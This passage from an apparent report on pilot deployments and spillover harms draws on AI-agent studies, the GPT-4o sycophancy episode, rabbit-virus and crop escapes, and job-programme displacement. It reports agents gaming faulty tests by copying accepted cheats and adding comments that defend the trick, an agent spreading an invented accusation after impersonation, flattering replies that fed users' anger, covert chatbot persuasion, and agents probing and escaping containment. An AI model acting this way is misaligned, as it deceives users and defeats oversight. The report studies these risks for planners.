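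The method fails when people in the pilot towns have contacts in the comparison towns. Suppose a full release would raise the share of illegal decks by 12 percentage points, 8 from the chatbot's own advice and 4 from what people hear from others. If a quarter of each person's contacts live in the other group of towns, the share rises by 11 points in the pilot towns and by 1 in the comparison towns, so the planners measure an effect of 10. If half do, they measure 8, which leaves out the entire effect of what people hear from others.

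Planners can sometimes limit these effects by changing how they group cases. Builders often work in several towns, so it might make sense to put all of one firm's jobs in the same group. That wouldn't stop effects from spreading through an online forum where homeowners from everywhere trade advice.

Agents may move between communities even more readily than people. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) studied the first 12 days of Moltbook, a social network where every account belongs to an AI agent. Of almost 47,000 agents, 27.9% were active in more than one community, compared with 7.5% of users on human platforms. A researcher who assigned Moltbook communities to different conditions would have had trouble keeping the conditions separate.

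### How many cases one case leads to

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of further cases that each case causes. A case might be an infected patient, a person who believes a false rule about decks or an agent that has picked up a bad habit. When R is below 1, one case leads on average to

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

cases in total, including the first. An R of 0.8 gives five cases, and an R of 0.95 gives 20. Spillover of this kind is limited, but planners who counted only the first case would still underestimate the harm by a factor of five or 20.

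When R is above 1, a few cases can grow into many. At an R of 1.5, one case leads on average to about 58 new cases in the tenth round alone. Growth slows only when most of the people or agents who could be affected already have been, or when someone intervenes.

A chain of cases can still die out early by chance. If each case causes a random number of further cases, following a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, a chain that starts with one case dies out about 42% of the time. A chain that starts with ten cases dies out about once in 6,000 times. So if one bad rumour fizzled out during a pilot, that is weak evidence that the next one will.

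R also depends on how many contacts each case has, which a small pilot may reduce. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough rule for ideas that agents pass to one another. An idea tends to grow exponentially once agents meet more than 1/p others, where p is the probability that an agent passes the idea on at each meeting. If p is 5%, the threshold is 20. In a pilot where each agent meets eight others, R is 0.4 and a case leads to fewer than two in total. After a wide release in which each agent meets 40 others, R is 2.

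The economic models of Gans and of Guerreiro and colleagues assume that damage grows in proportion to use. Here, multiplying the number of contacts by five turns a harm that dies out into one that keeps growing, and the people running the pilot will see no sign of this unless someone has measured p.

### Vaid's experiments on cheating agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how bad behaviour spreads between agents. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the methods and predictions beforehand. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. They were told not to write code just to pass the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent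 as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Planners who tested one agent alone would have had little warning of this.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each connected to six neighbours whose code it could see. One agent in each network always cheated, on Vaid's instructions, and 64 others always submitted honest code. No work carried an "accepted" label. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, growing by about 40% a round.

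Most of that early cheating must have started without the planted cheater, which had only six neighbours, while about 21 of the 191 other agents in a network (11%) cheated. Seeing honest teammates fail seems to have been one cause. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, and none did when the record was empty. Cutting the links between agents would therefore reduce such cheating but not eliminate it.

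Vaid also varied the shape of the networks. In some, an agent's neighbours were mostly each other's neighbours, as in a village. In others, links ran at random across the whole network. Cheating reached 26% of agents in the village-like networks and 34% in the random ones. One would expect such a difference if links between distant groups help a habit spread, but the experiment was too small to establish that the difference was real.

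None of these figures measures R in real deployments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a fault that made honest success impossible. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The task mattered as much as the model. On the second problem in the network experiment, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A permit office would also have different numbers of contacts, and people there would sometimes read the files.

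The experiments are more useful for choosing precautions. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed work also cheated. If a permit agent wrongly marks an application complete, removing the bad entry from the files other agents read may therefore be safer than labeling it as wrong, though Vaid did not test removal.

Replacing agents with new ones mostly stopped the cheating from spreading. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. This kind of spread is therefore easier to reverse than most harms in a pilot, provided staff know which agents to replace.

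### Why the same habit fades in one team and grows in another

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive a formula for R in a similar setting. Each agent sees k earlier programs that passed an automated check. If a small share x of those programs are cheats, the chance that an agent sees one is about kx. It then cheats successfully with probability θ₁. Agents that see no cheat pass honestly with probability u₀. The share of cheats among the next set of passing programs is therefore about kθ₁x/u₀, which gives

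R = kθ₁/u₀

Suppose each agent sees five programs and copies a cheat 4% of the time. If honest attempts pass 80% of the time, R is 0.25 and cheating fades. If the task is so hard that honest attempts pass only 10% of the time, R is 2 and cheating spreads, because there are few passing honest programs to dilute the cheats. The formula assumes that no agent cheats without having seen a cheat, but some of Vaid's agents did.

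The experiments fit the formula reasonably well. Across the full set of tasks, honest programs generally diluted the cheats as work passed from agent to agent. But on hard tasks, cheating continued in several chains after the original cheater had left, and in one model it grew. The copied code had also gained more persuasive comments arguing that the trick was legitimate. A pilot that starts with easy permit applications might not reveal this problem.

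Hu and colleagues deliberately trained the first agents in a way that led them to cheat, so these results don't show how often such a chain would begin. They also found large differences between models. After seeing three programs from one of the cheating agents, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in about half of its attempts and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. In Vaid's experiments, a newer Claude model resisted completely while several OpenAI models copied freely. Planners therefore can't use one reproduction number for all AI agents, and a vendor's change of model mid-pilot could raise or lower the pilot's number a great deal.

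A warning helps most when it comes early. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested ideas designed to make agents pass them on, and found that a short warning in an agent's instructions almost completely prevented it from adopting them. They call the risk of such spread "real but currently limited", partly because harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. In Vaid's teams, a colleague's warning brought cheating down to 20%, but 82% of agents still cheated after the same warning if the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record.

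The ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested also spread much less in teams of six when the first agent could write to only one of the others. A permit office could use a similar layout by having a single agent read outside email and pass on only what the others need. Many of the ideas changed as agents restated them, which would make monitoring the traffic harder. A filter that looked for the original wording could miss a version that was still spreading.

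### Agents with live accounts

There is less evidence from agents in ordinary use. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in agents with real email accounts and shared chat channels. One agent accepted a set of rules that an outsider could secretly edit, and sent a link to those rules to another agent unprompted. In a later trial, a researcher posed as the agent's owner and told it an invented story about a dangerous person. The agent emailed the accusation to all its contacts, and within minutes several people wrote to ask about it.

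The same channels also carried good advice. One agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two worked out a safety policy together. Cutting agents off from each other would have prevented this exchange too. Shapira and colleagues report case studies from a handful of agents, most of which needed constant human help, so nobody can calculate a rate from these cases.

Estimates from larger platforms are hard to interpret. Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked how agents on Moltbook came to mention tools and techniques, and estimated reproduction numbers between 1.26 and 3.53. They used the formula 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of agents that mentioned the topic. As they acknowledge, the result is above 1 whenever any agent mentions the topic. If a tenth of the agents mentioned a tool only because their owners had given them similar instructions, the formula would still give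 1.11.

The timing of posts is a better test. Mentions of harmless topics, and of topics with both good and bad uses, clustered in a way that would rarely happen by chance. For risky topics, such as ways to attack software, chance could easily explain the pattern. Zerhoudi and colleagues also conclude that R would stay above 1 for every type of topic even if transmission were cut by 70%. But by their own rule, R falls in proportion to transmission, so an R of 1.26 would drop to about 0.4.

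Observers can also easily mistake similar behaviour among agents for influence between them. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread among a real group of agents through a message board, but notes that the agents most likely to find the board were already looking for ways to cheat.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its small test

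People can also miss a harm because users like the behavior that causes it. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had first tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and went ahead.

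A larger test of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion. The test measured signals such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, and people tend to rate flattering replies well. It also could not record effects on anyone other than the user. If the model encouraged a man's anger at his wife, the test might record his thumbs-up but not how the reply affected her. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and said that doubts about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the user tests looked good.

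By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff could see that something was wrong with the release, and they changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could stop people using the faulty version because it ran the model on its own servers and had saved the earlier version. It could not reverse anything that people had already done on the model's advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a harm to one user in a million would have affected about 500 people.

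### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt that chatbots can plant ideas in their users, who then spread them to everyone else. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who first used it normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally.

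Support for the policy moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which was within the margin of error. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small shift of borderline statistical significance. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the treated users had seen the policy mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot. Even then, 40% never saw it mentioned. But users whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up were no more persuaded, so rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. Treated users were also somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

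If a chatbot's direct effect is small, its users have little to pass on to others. If 1,000 people use such a chatbot and ten change their minds, an R of 0.5 would bring the total number of people affected to 20. The result also shows that a short, artificial test can overstate a harm as well as miss one. Anyone who had seen only the 21-point result might have refused a pilot that was fairly safe in this respect.

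Velez and colleagues measured only the users' own opinions, so they can't say whether anyone repeated the arguments to friends. Their design would also have hidden some of that effect, because the chatbot argued for the policy with opponents and against it with supporters, so whatever users passed on would have partly cancelled out. If a company pushed everyone the same way, the effects would add up. The study also covers only political opinion on one issue. A homeowner who asks a permit chatbot about her deck wants to be told what to do, so her conversation is closer to the openly persuasive one.

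### Users who want to keep a model

Users can also make a system harder to withdraw. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) says some of these users needed more time to move their work to another model. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

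By then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), but on a service with 500 million users that would be half a million people. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had spent months learning the model's quirks and fitting their business to it, and who thought that paying customers should be able to choose. Others had come to treat it as a companion or a therapist. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's view that such attachment is itself a safety concern, because it can lead people to oppose a model's removal.

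Users who objected to losing GPT-4o organised a campaign to save it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of posts from the campaign, found that 6,262 posts, or about 11% of those the researchers could classify, concerned collective action. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions before the model disappeared. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the campaign was still going in October and that one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights. Once the weights were published, nobody could withdraw the model again.

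The resistance delayed GPT-4o's removal by about six months but did not prevent it. OpenAI was retiring an old product, and might not have delayed if the model had been dangerous. But the users' objections were partly reasonable, and a planner who ends a pilot should count users' losses as a harm. Users objected again in November 2026, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, according to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*.

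How long people have used a system seems to explain much of the difference in how strongly they resist losing it. The version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had been in use for less than a week, whereas GPT-4o had been available for 15 months when the company first tried to remove it. A permit office would probably meet less resistance if it ran a short pilot and told users on the first day when it would end. A short pilot would also leave less time for slow harms to appear.

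## Escapes from field trials of viruses and crops

Biologists ran pilots of things that can spread long before software companies did. Some of the viruses and crops they tested escaped, and enough time has passed to see how far they spread, what they cost and whether anyone could get them back.

### The rabbit virus on Wardang Island

In 1995 Australia had roughly 300 million wild European rabbits, an introduced species that strips pasture and eats native seedlings. A new virus was killing rabbits across Europe and Asia, and in 1991 Australian scientists had imported it into a high-security laboratory. It killed 98% of adult rabbits there and infected none of the 33 other species tested, according to *Rabbit calicivirus* (O'Brien and Thomas, 1998). But laboratory tests could not show whether the virus would spread among wild rabbits in natural warrens, or how the seasons would affect it.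 In March 1995 the scientists began field trials on Wardang Island, about 4 km off the coast of South Australia.

The staff of the rabbit virus trial took containment seriously, as Cooke and Fenner (2002) describe in *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease and the biological control of wild rabbits*. An electrified fence enclosed about 50 hectares, which contained ten one-hectare sites, each behind two more fences. Staff changed their clothes and disinfected their boots when they crossed a barrier. They fitted the rabbits with radio collars so that they could find carcasses and remove them within a day. They also kept a 300-metre strip around the enclosure free of rabbits. Adler (1996), in *Hippity hop goes the virus*, adds that workers checked the fences daily and tested the blood of wild rabbits outside the pens.

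The planners also took precautions against insects, because a 1991 study had suggested that flies could carry the virus. They treated the rabbits and burrows with insecticide, killed mosquito larvae in the swamps and trapped large numbers of flies.

In each experiment, staff put ten rabbits in a site, infected two and watched the other eight. At some sites none of the eight caught the virus, while at one it quickly killed seven. Its reproduction number therefore varied widely between warrens.

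Another experiment began on 13 September, and warm weather a few days later brought out more insects. By 23 September the virus was spreading between pens. The table combines dates from *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease* (Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues, 2014) and *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996). CSIRO, the national science agency, carried out the investigation reported in the 1996 document, and MLA, the livestock industry's research body, published it.

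| What happened in 1995 | Probable date | When people found out |
|---|---|---|
| Blowflies carried the virus out of the quarantine area | By 24 September | Later, when a laboratory tested trapped flies |
| A rabbit elsewhere on the island caught it | 24 September | 29 September |
| It reached the mainland coast | 1 October | 12 October |
| It reached two places more than 300 km away | Between 12 and 22 October | 25 and 26 October |

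Staff poisoned the island's rabbits, destroyed their warrens, and recorded the last active case there on 19 October. But the virus had probably reached the mainland two days after they found the first infected rabbit outside quarantine. The authorities had a plan ready for this, Operation Garter, but it also failed, according to Effler (2015), in *Australia's War against Rabbits*. Sealing off the stretch of coast where the virus first appeared might not have helped, because the virus may have travelled inland directly from the island. Samples from one distant site matched those from the island exactly but differed slightly from the coastal sample.

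Insects are the most likely carriers. The winds were blowing in the right direction, and projected insect movements for 12 to 14 October fit the pattern of spread. In later experiments, the virus survived in blowflies for up to nine days, and their droppings contained enough of it to infect a rabbit. CSIRO's investigators ruled out accidental spread by staff within the quarantine area and thought scavenging birds were unimportant. Still, O'Brien and Thomas say nobody has conclusively established the cause.

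The planners had therefore identified the probable route in advance, but wrongly assumed their controls would block it. If 10,000 flies feed on infected carcasses and insecticide and traps kill 99% of them, 100 survive. A 99% cut in an ordinary pollutant would usually be a great success, but a single fly can be enough to start an epidemic because the virus multiplies in the next rabbit.

Stricter insect control would also have made the trial less informative, since its purpose was to see how the virus spread in natural conditions. Australia had already learned from myxoma, an earlier rabbit virus, that a trial without insect carriers can badly underestimate spread. Myxoma's first field trials were in very dry country without mosquitoes, and the virus barely spread. Further trials followed in wetter areas, and from December 1950 it spread from one or more of those sites across much of south-eastern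 Australia in a single summer, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*.

### How the escape pre-empted the decision

The Wardang trial was supposed to help governments decide whether to release the virus, with a release due in 1998. They asked for public comments only from November 1995, when the virus was already spreading on the mainland. Of 472 responses, 78% supported a release and 9% opposed it. Ministers authorised the release in September 1996, when refusing would no longer have kept the virus out of Australia. Official releases began the next month. A speaker quoted by CSIRO says there would have been "a much bigger discussion phase", but that it "was just left behind".

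New Zealand had helped pay for the research, and its public was much more evenly divided. Its government decided in July 1997 not to introduce the virus, but the virus was there a month later, allegedly because a farmer had smuggled it in. Other farmers reportedly put infected rabbits through kitchen blenders and spread the mixture on carrot bait.

Many people considered the Australian outcome good. The virus cut rabbit numbers by 95% in one month at a monitored site in the Flinders Ranges, according to *The initial impact of rabbit hemorrhagic disease on European rabbit populations* (1998), and by 60% nationally. Native shrubs began to regrow in some places, and feral cats declined at two study sites. But the results were uneven, with estimated reductions in Queensland ranging from 43% to 94% between sites, according to *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus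 cuniculus) populations* (Story, Berman and colleagues, 2004).

The escape hurt the wild rabbit meat industry, which had employed the equivalent of 68 full-time shooters and 70 meat processors and virtually ceased afterwards. Critics also feared that the virus would adapt to other species, perhaps including people. In 2002 Cooke and Fenner still considered the virus highly specific to rabbits.

The good outcome supports the laboratory finding that the virus was harmless to other animals. It is not evidence that the containment was adequate, because the same fences and fly traps would have let out a virus that killed wallabies. *Domestic European Rabbits Oryctolagus cuniculus* notes that the rules for this kind of research are now very strict and that scientists must assess new high-risk viruses in secure facilities before they ask for permission to release them, so a fenced island would no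 longer be enough for such viruses.

### Six releases of engineered crops

Pollen and seed are also hard to keep in one field. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, lists six known cases in which unauthorised engineered crops got into food, animal feed or crops grown for either.

| Year | Crop | Cause | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | StarLink corn | Cross-pollination, and mixing after harvest | Third party |
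| 2002 | ProdiGene corn, containing a protein for pig vaccine | Cross-pollination, and plants that regrew after a trial | Government inspectors |
| 2004 | Bt10 corn | Mislabelled seed | Third party |
| 2006 | LibertyLink rice 601 | Not determined | Third party |
| 2006 | LibertyLink rice 604 | Not determined | Third party |
| 2008 | Event 32 corn | Under investigation at the time | Developer |

Not all of these were escapes from trials. StarLink was a commercial crop that regulators had approved for animals but not for people, and Bt10 was released through a labelling mistake. ProdiGene's corn did come from field trials. Dow, which developed Event 32, thought the seed had probably mixed with commercial seed at a research field, and both rice varieties had grown at a research station.

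LibertyLink rice was the most expensive of the trial crops. Bayer engineered it to survive one of the company's weedkillers but never sold variety 601, which grew between 1999 and 2001 at a research station affiliated with Louisiana State University. The station also grew an ordinary long-grain rice called Cheniere. In July 2006, Bayer told the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) that it had found the engineered material in Cheniere.

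That August, the USDA announced the discovery. Japan banned American long-grain rice. The European Union, which had been taking up to a tenth of American long-grain exports, imposed emergency testing and turned away so many shipments that the trade effectively ended. In December, tests found engineered material in a second ordinary variety, Clearfield 131. Investigators traced it to LibertyLink 604, and in March 2007 the USDA stopped the sale and planting of Clearfield 131 seed.

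Regulators said the rice was safe to eat. In November 2006 the USDA approved variety 601 because it closely resembled a rice it had already cleared, though as in Australia, the approval came after the release. The approval made the rice legal in the United States, but foreign buyers did not have to accept it. An environmental group put the worldwide cost of the two incidents at between $741 million and $1.285 billion. The investigators never established how either variety got out, and the USDA took no action against Bayer. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay rice farmers up to $750 million to settle their claims. Most of the harm fell on people who had no part in the trials, and it did not depend on the rice being dangerous.

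Genetically modified wheat took even longer to turn up. Between 1998 and 2005, Monsanto ran about 100 field trials in 16 states of wheat that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate, then abandoned the wheat over doubts about the market. In spring 2013, a farmer in eastern Oregon sprayed glyphosate on an 80-acre field, and some wheat plants survived. Tests showed they were Monsanto's variety. The USDA had approved trials in Oregon in 2001, but never on that field, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unapproved Genetically Modified Wheat Discovered in Oregon and Montana*.

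Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases for several months. Investigators closed the case in September 2014 without learning how the wheat had reached the field. They found none in commercial supplies. Two months later Monsanto agreed to pay $2.1 million into a fund for farmers and $250,000 to growers' associations, without admitting liability. By then a different engineered wheat had turned up in Montana, at a research centre where trials had ended in 2003.

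The Oregon farmer noticed the wheat only because it survived a weedkiller that should have killed it. If Monsanto had been testing a change in the grain's protein content, the plants would have died like any others, and nobody would have known they were there.

Even a known escape can be hard to reverse. In 2003 wind carried seed heads of an engineered lawn grass out of a trial in Oregon, and court evidence showed that the grass had pollinated wild relatives. Four years later its developer, Scotts, was still looking for plants to remove, according to the *Noncompliance History* kept by APHIS, the USDA service that oversees the trials.

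### How often trials escape

These cases are memorable because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often trials fail. Between 1987 and 2007 the USDA issued more than 13,000 approvals for field trials, many of them covering several sites. The six known releases amount to about one per 2,200 approvals, or about one per 3,300 without StarLink and Bt10. The agencies found no harm to human or animal health from any of the six. The trials were also productive, and by July 2008 the USDA had cleared 73 applications for unrestricted planting. A supporter of field trials could reasonably call this an excellent record.

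The release rate is uncertain because, according to GAO, nobody knows the total number of releases. If monitoring catches one release in ten, the six known cases would suggest about 60 in total, or one for every 220 approvals. If it catches one in 100, they would suggest about 600, or one for every 22 approvals.

Monitoring probably missed some releases. More than 90% of the approvals used a simpler procedure for lower-risk crops, and in the years GAO examined, the USDA chose only about a third of those trials for inspection. Inspectors checked records, looked at the fields and interviewed staff, but did no routine genetic testing, although engineered rice looks like ordinary rice. The Environmental Protection Agency left most inspections of its own trials to the states, and neither made them a priority. Developers reported most of the known violations, and government inspectors detected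 only one of the six releases.

A broader count gives a much higher rate. From January 2003 to August 2007, the USDA recorded 98 violations or possible violations that could have released an engineered plant into the environment, or about one for every 71 permits and notifications. But this number probably exaggerates the problem, since it includes cases in which an animal got into a field or the buffer around a trial was too narrow, and the USDA concluded that none of them did environmental harm.

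GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found that the USDA still knew little about how often engineered crops mixed with others. One of the report's recommendations for finding out more remained open in July 2024.

The claim about health is better supported than the count of releases because it does not depend mainly on monitoring. In four of the six cases, the escaped material was very similar to something regulators had already reviewed, and officials stopped ProdiGene's contaminated soybeans before anyone could eat them. But this evidence applies only to those crops, so a developer testing something more dangerous could use the escape rate as a rough guide but could not assume that escapes would be harmless.

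The average cost per trial can also be high even when escapes are rare. Dividing the environmental group's estimate for the rice incidents by all 13,000 approvals gives $57,000 to $99,000 per approval. Field trials may well be worth that much on average, but a few thousand trials without an expensive escape would have provided little evidence of this cost.

### Containment that worked

In 2003 the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred was growing engineered corn at a research nursery. Tests required by the Environmental Protection Agency found contamination in 12 leaves among 337,000 leaf and seed samples from the surrounding fields. The company destroyed the affected corn at once, and none of it entered food or feed. Investigators found that Pioneer had not violated its permit.

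Pollen still spread, but Pioneer's design worked because the neighbouring corn was also for research, so the company could destroy it without a public recall. The size of the test also mattered. If contamination was spread evenly at 12 in 337,000, checking 1,000 samples would have had only about a 3.5% chance of finding any.

In 2002, inspectors found ProdiGene's vaccine corn growing among soybeans and ordered the company to remove it. Someone harvested the field before the corn was removed, and the beans went into a grain store with 500,000 bushels of soybeans. Officials blocked the sale of all the soybeans there and had them destroyed at ProdiGene's expense. They could do this because the soybeans were still in one place, but a few weeks later the beans from the field might have been in hundreds of products.

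Even the rabbit virus's spread has proved reversible in the right conditions. The virus reached Mexico in December 1988 in a shipment of Chinese rabbit meat. The authorities eventually eradicated it because Mexico has no wild European rabbits, so it could survive only in domestic ones. In Europe, the virus persisted after it spread to wild rabbits.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

A pilot that gives participants a model's weights most closely resembles the Wardang Island trial. Some people will want to spread copies, as the farmers in New Zealand wanted to spread the virus. Access can also leak through routes that planners know about but misjudge. Blowflies were such a route for the virus, and a contractor's access to Mythos Preview and the software-installation service that OpenAI's agents got out through played much the same role. Detection was late in these cases too. Anthropic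 took seven months to find one of its break-ins, though that is short compared with the eight years between the last wheat trials and the discovery in Oregon.

A developer can switch off hosted software for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with the faulty version of GPT-4o, but nobody could have done that with a virus in millions of rabbits. Developers can also search their records, as Anthropic did, whereas the USDA could not examine every rice field. A permit office's use of a hosted model is therefore more like the outbreak in Mexico, where the virus could live only among animals that people kept, though switching off the model would not recall the emails it had already sent.

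In other respects, the biological cases may make AI look safer than it is. The virus crossed Queensland at about 91 km a month, while a stolen model can be copied across the world in hours. OpenAI's agents also looked for gaps in their containment, which a virus doesn't do.

Comparing AI with biology can also make AI look more dangerous. The virus could reproduce wherever there were enough rabbits, and Story and colleagues saw no outbreaks where there were fewer than 12 susceptible rabbits per square kilometre. A stolen copy of a very large model can run in fewer places because it needs specialised hardware. But the copy stays usable even when it isn't running, so one on a forgotten disk will still work years later.

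AI pilots could usefully borrow a precaution from crop regulation. After StarLink, the Environmental Protection Agency began requiring developers of pesticide-producing crops to supply a quick test for the new gene before registration. An AI developer could similarly register an identity for each pilot agent and attach it as a label to everything the agent sends, so that recipients would know whom to contact. This might have helped Hugging Face, which at first didn't know whose agents had broken in. An agent might drop the label or use a stolen account, so the developer would also need to mark traffic at a point the agent could not alter. Even then, the label would not help anyone find model weights that had been copied to an outside computer.

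## Side effects of social and public-service pilots on people outside them

A social programme can affect outsiders without anything escaping from it, because participants and non-participants compete for the same jobs or catch the same infections. The rabbit virus had to leave Wardang Island before it could affect anyone on the mainland.

### Who lost jobs in the French trial

In 2007 the French Ministry of Labour began paying private agencies to help young graduates who had been out of steady work for at least six months. Each graduate who accepted was supposed to meet a personal adviser every week. An agency received 25% of its fee when a graduate enrolled, 40% when the graduate signed a job contract for at least six months, and the rest if the graduate was still employed six months later.

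Most earlier evaluations of schemes to help job-seekers had compared people who got help with people who did not, and had found benefits. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) tested whether those benefits came at other job-seekers' expense. They sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each of five levels, offering help to none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its eligible graduates. They then randomly chose which graduates would be offered help.

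The table gives the results after eight months for graduates who had no job when the trial began.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in the share with a long-term job |
|---|---|---|
| Offered help | Others in the same areas | +2.5 percentage points |
| Not offered help, in areas where others were | Graduates in untouched areas | −2.1 points |
| Offered help | Graduates in untouched areas | +0.4 points |

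More than four fifths of the apparent benefit therefore came at the neighbours' expense. Without the 47 untouched areas, the researchers would have had only the first row, and the ministry could have announced a success.

Fewer than half of these graduates enrolled when an agency offered them help, so the effect on those who enrolled was larger than the average across everyone offered it. Every 1,000 participants seemed to gain 57 long-term jobs compared with others in the same areas. Compared with areas without the programme, they gained 36, while about 48 fewer of the 2,300 non-participants around them found long-term jobs. The programme cost €585 more per person than the ordinary employment service. €100,000 bought almost ten long-term jobs if displacement is ignored, but none once Crépon and colleagues counted it. By 12 months, participants were no longer ahead of others in their areas.

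The figures imply a net loss of 12 jobs per 1,000 participants, but Crépon and colleagues warn against taking that literally because the true effect could easily be zero. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level. It was unexpectedly concentrated among men and did not clearly grow with the share of graduates offered help.

The evidence is stronger for weak job markets. J-PAL, a research network that several of the economists belong to, reports that in areas with high unemployment after the 2008 recession began, graduates who were not offered job-search help were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than graduates in areas without the program. This fits the economists' model, in which employers do not create enough extra jobs to absorb people who search harder. In a slump, the shortage of jobs limits employment much more than poor searching does, so an adviser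 mostly helps one person get a job ahead of another.

Displacement is not inevitable, though. Crépon and colleagues cite a study of a British programme for young unemployed people that found no significant effect on outsiders, but also a Danish study that found hints of a substantial loss for them.

### Worm treatment that helped untreated children

A deworming project in Kenya benefited people outside it. Miguel and Kremer (2004), in *Worms*, studied the project, which gave drugs to pupils at 75 primary schools. Intestinal worms spread through soil and water contaminated by infected people, so a treated child is less likely to infect others. The project started in 25 schools in 1998, another 25 in 1999 and the last 25 in 2001, and the schools still waiting served as the comparison.

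Absence in the treated schools fell by about a quarter, or roughly seven percentage points. Miguel and Kremer also found fewer infections and better attendance among untreated pupils in both the treated schools and nearby schools. Test scores did not improve.

Miguel and Kremer argue that a trial that treated only some pupils in a school could underestimate the benefit in two ways. It would compare treated pupils with classmates who had also become healthier, and it would leave out the classmates' own gain. Similarly, comparing users of the permit chatbot with non-users understated the harm.

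Researchers dispute how far the benefit spread. Miguel and Kremer shared their data and published a replication guide, also called *Worms* (2014). In 2015 epidemiologists at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine reanalysed the data and corrected several errors. One was that the original code had counted only the 12 nearest schools when measuring exposure to treated pupils within six kilometres. The results for pupils in treated schools mostly held up, but the evidence of benefits to other schools became much weaker. A second reanalysis found that the strength of the attendance result depended on how one combined the two years of data.

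Miguel, Kremer and a colleague replied that the reduction in infections at schools within about three kilometres survived the corrections, but that the estimates for greater distances were too imprecise to use. The evidence therefore supports a benefit to untreated classmates fairly well, but not a benefit several kilometres away.

### What a small pilot cannot show

Suppose an agency helps 50 of a city's 10,000 job-seekers, and three of them get jobs that would otherwise have gone to others in the city. The other 9,950 job-seekers then get three fewer jobs, which lowers their average chance of finding work by 0.03 percentage points. If about 35% of job-seekers normally find work, a trial would need roughly 40 million people in each group to detect such a change reliably.

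If the agency helps 5,000 people with the same success, the other 5,000 lose 300 jobs. Their chance of finding work falls by six points, a drop that researchers could detect with about 1,000 people in each group. The small pilot displaced just as many people per participant, but it reduced each outsider's chance of finding work by too little to measure.

Even the French trial had this problem. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job-seekers on average, so offering help to 75% of them instead of 25% added less than ten percentage points to the share of all young job-seekers who were offered help. This may be why Crépon and colleagues could not show that the loss grew with the size of the programme.

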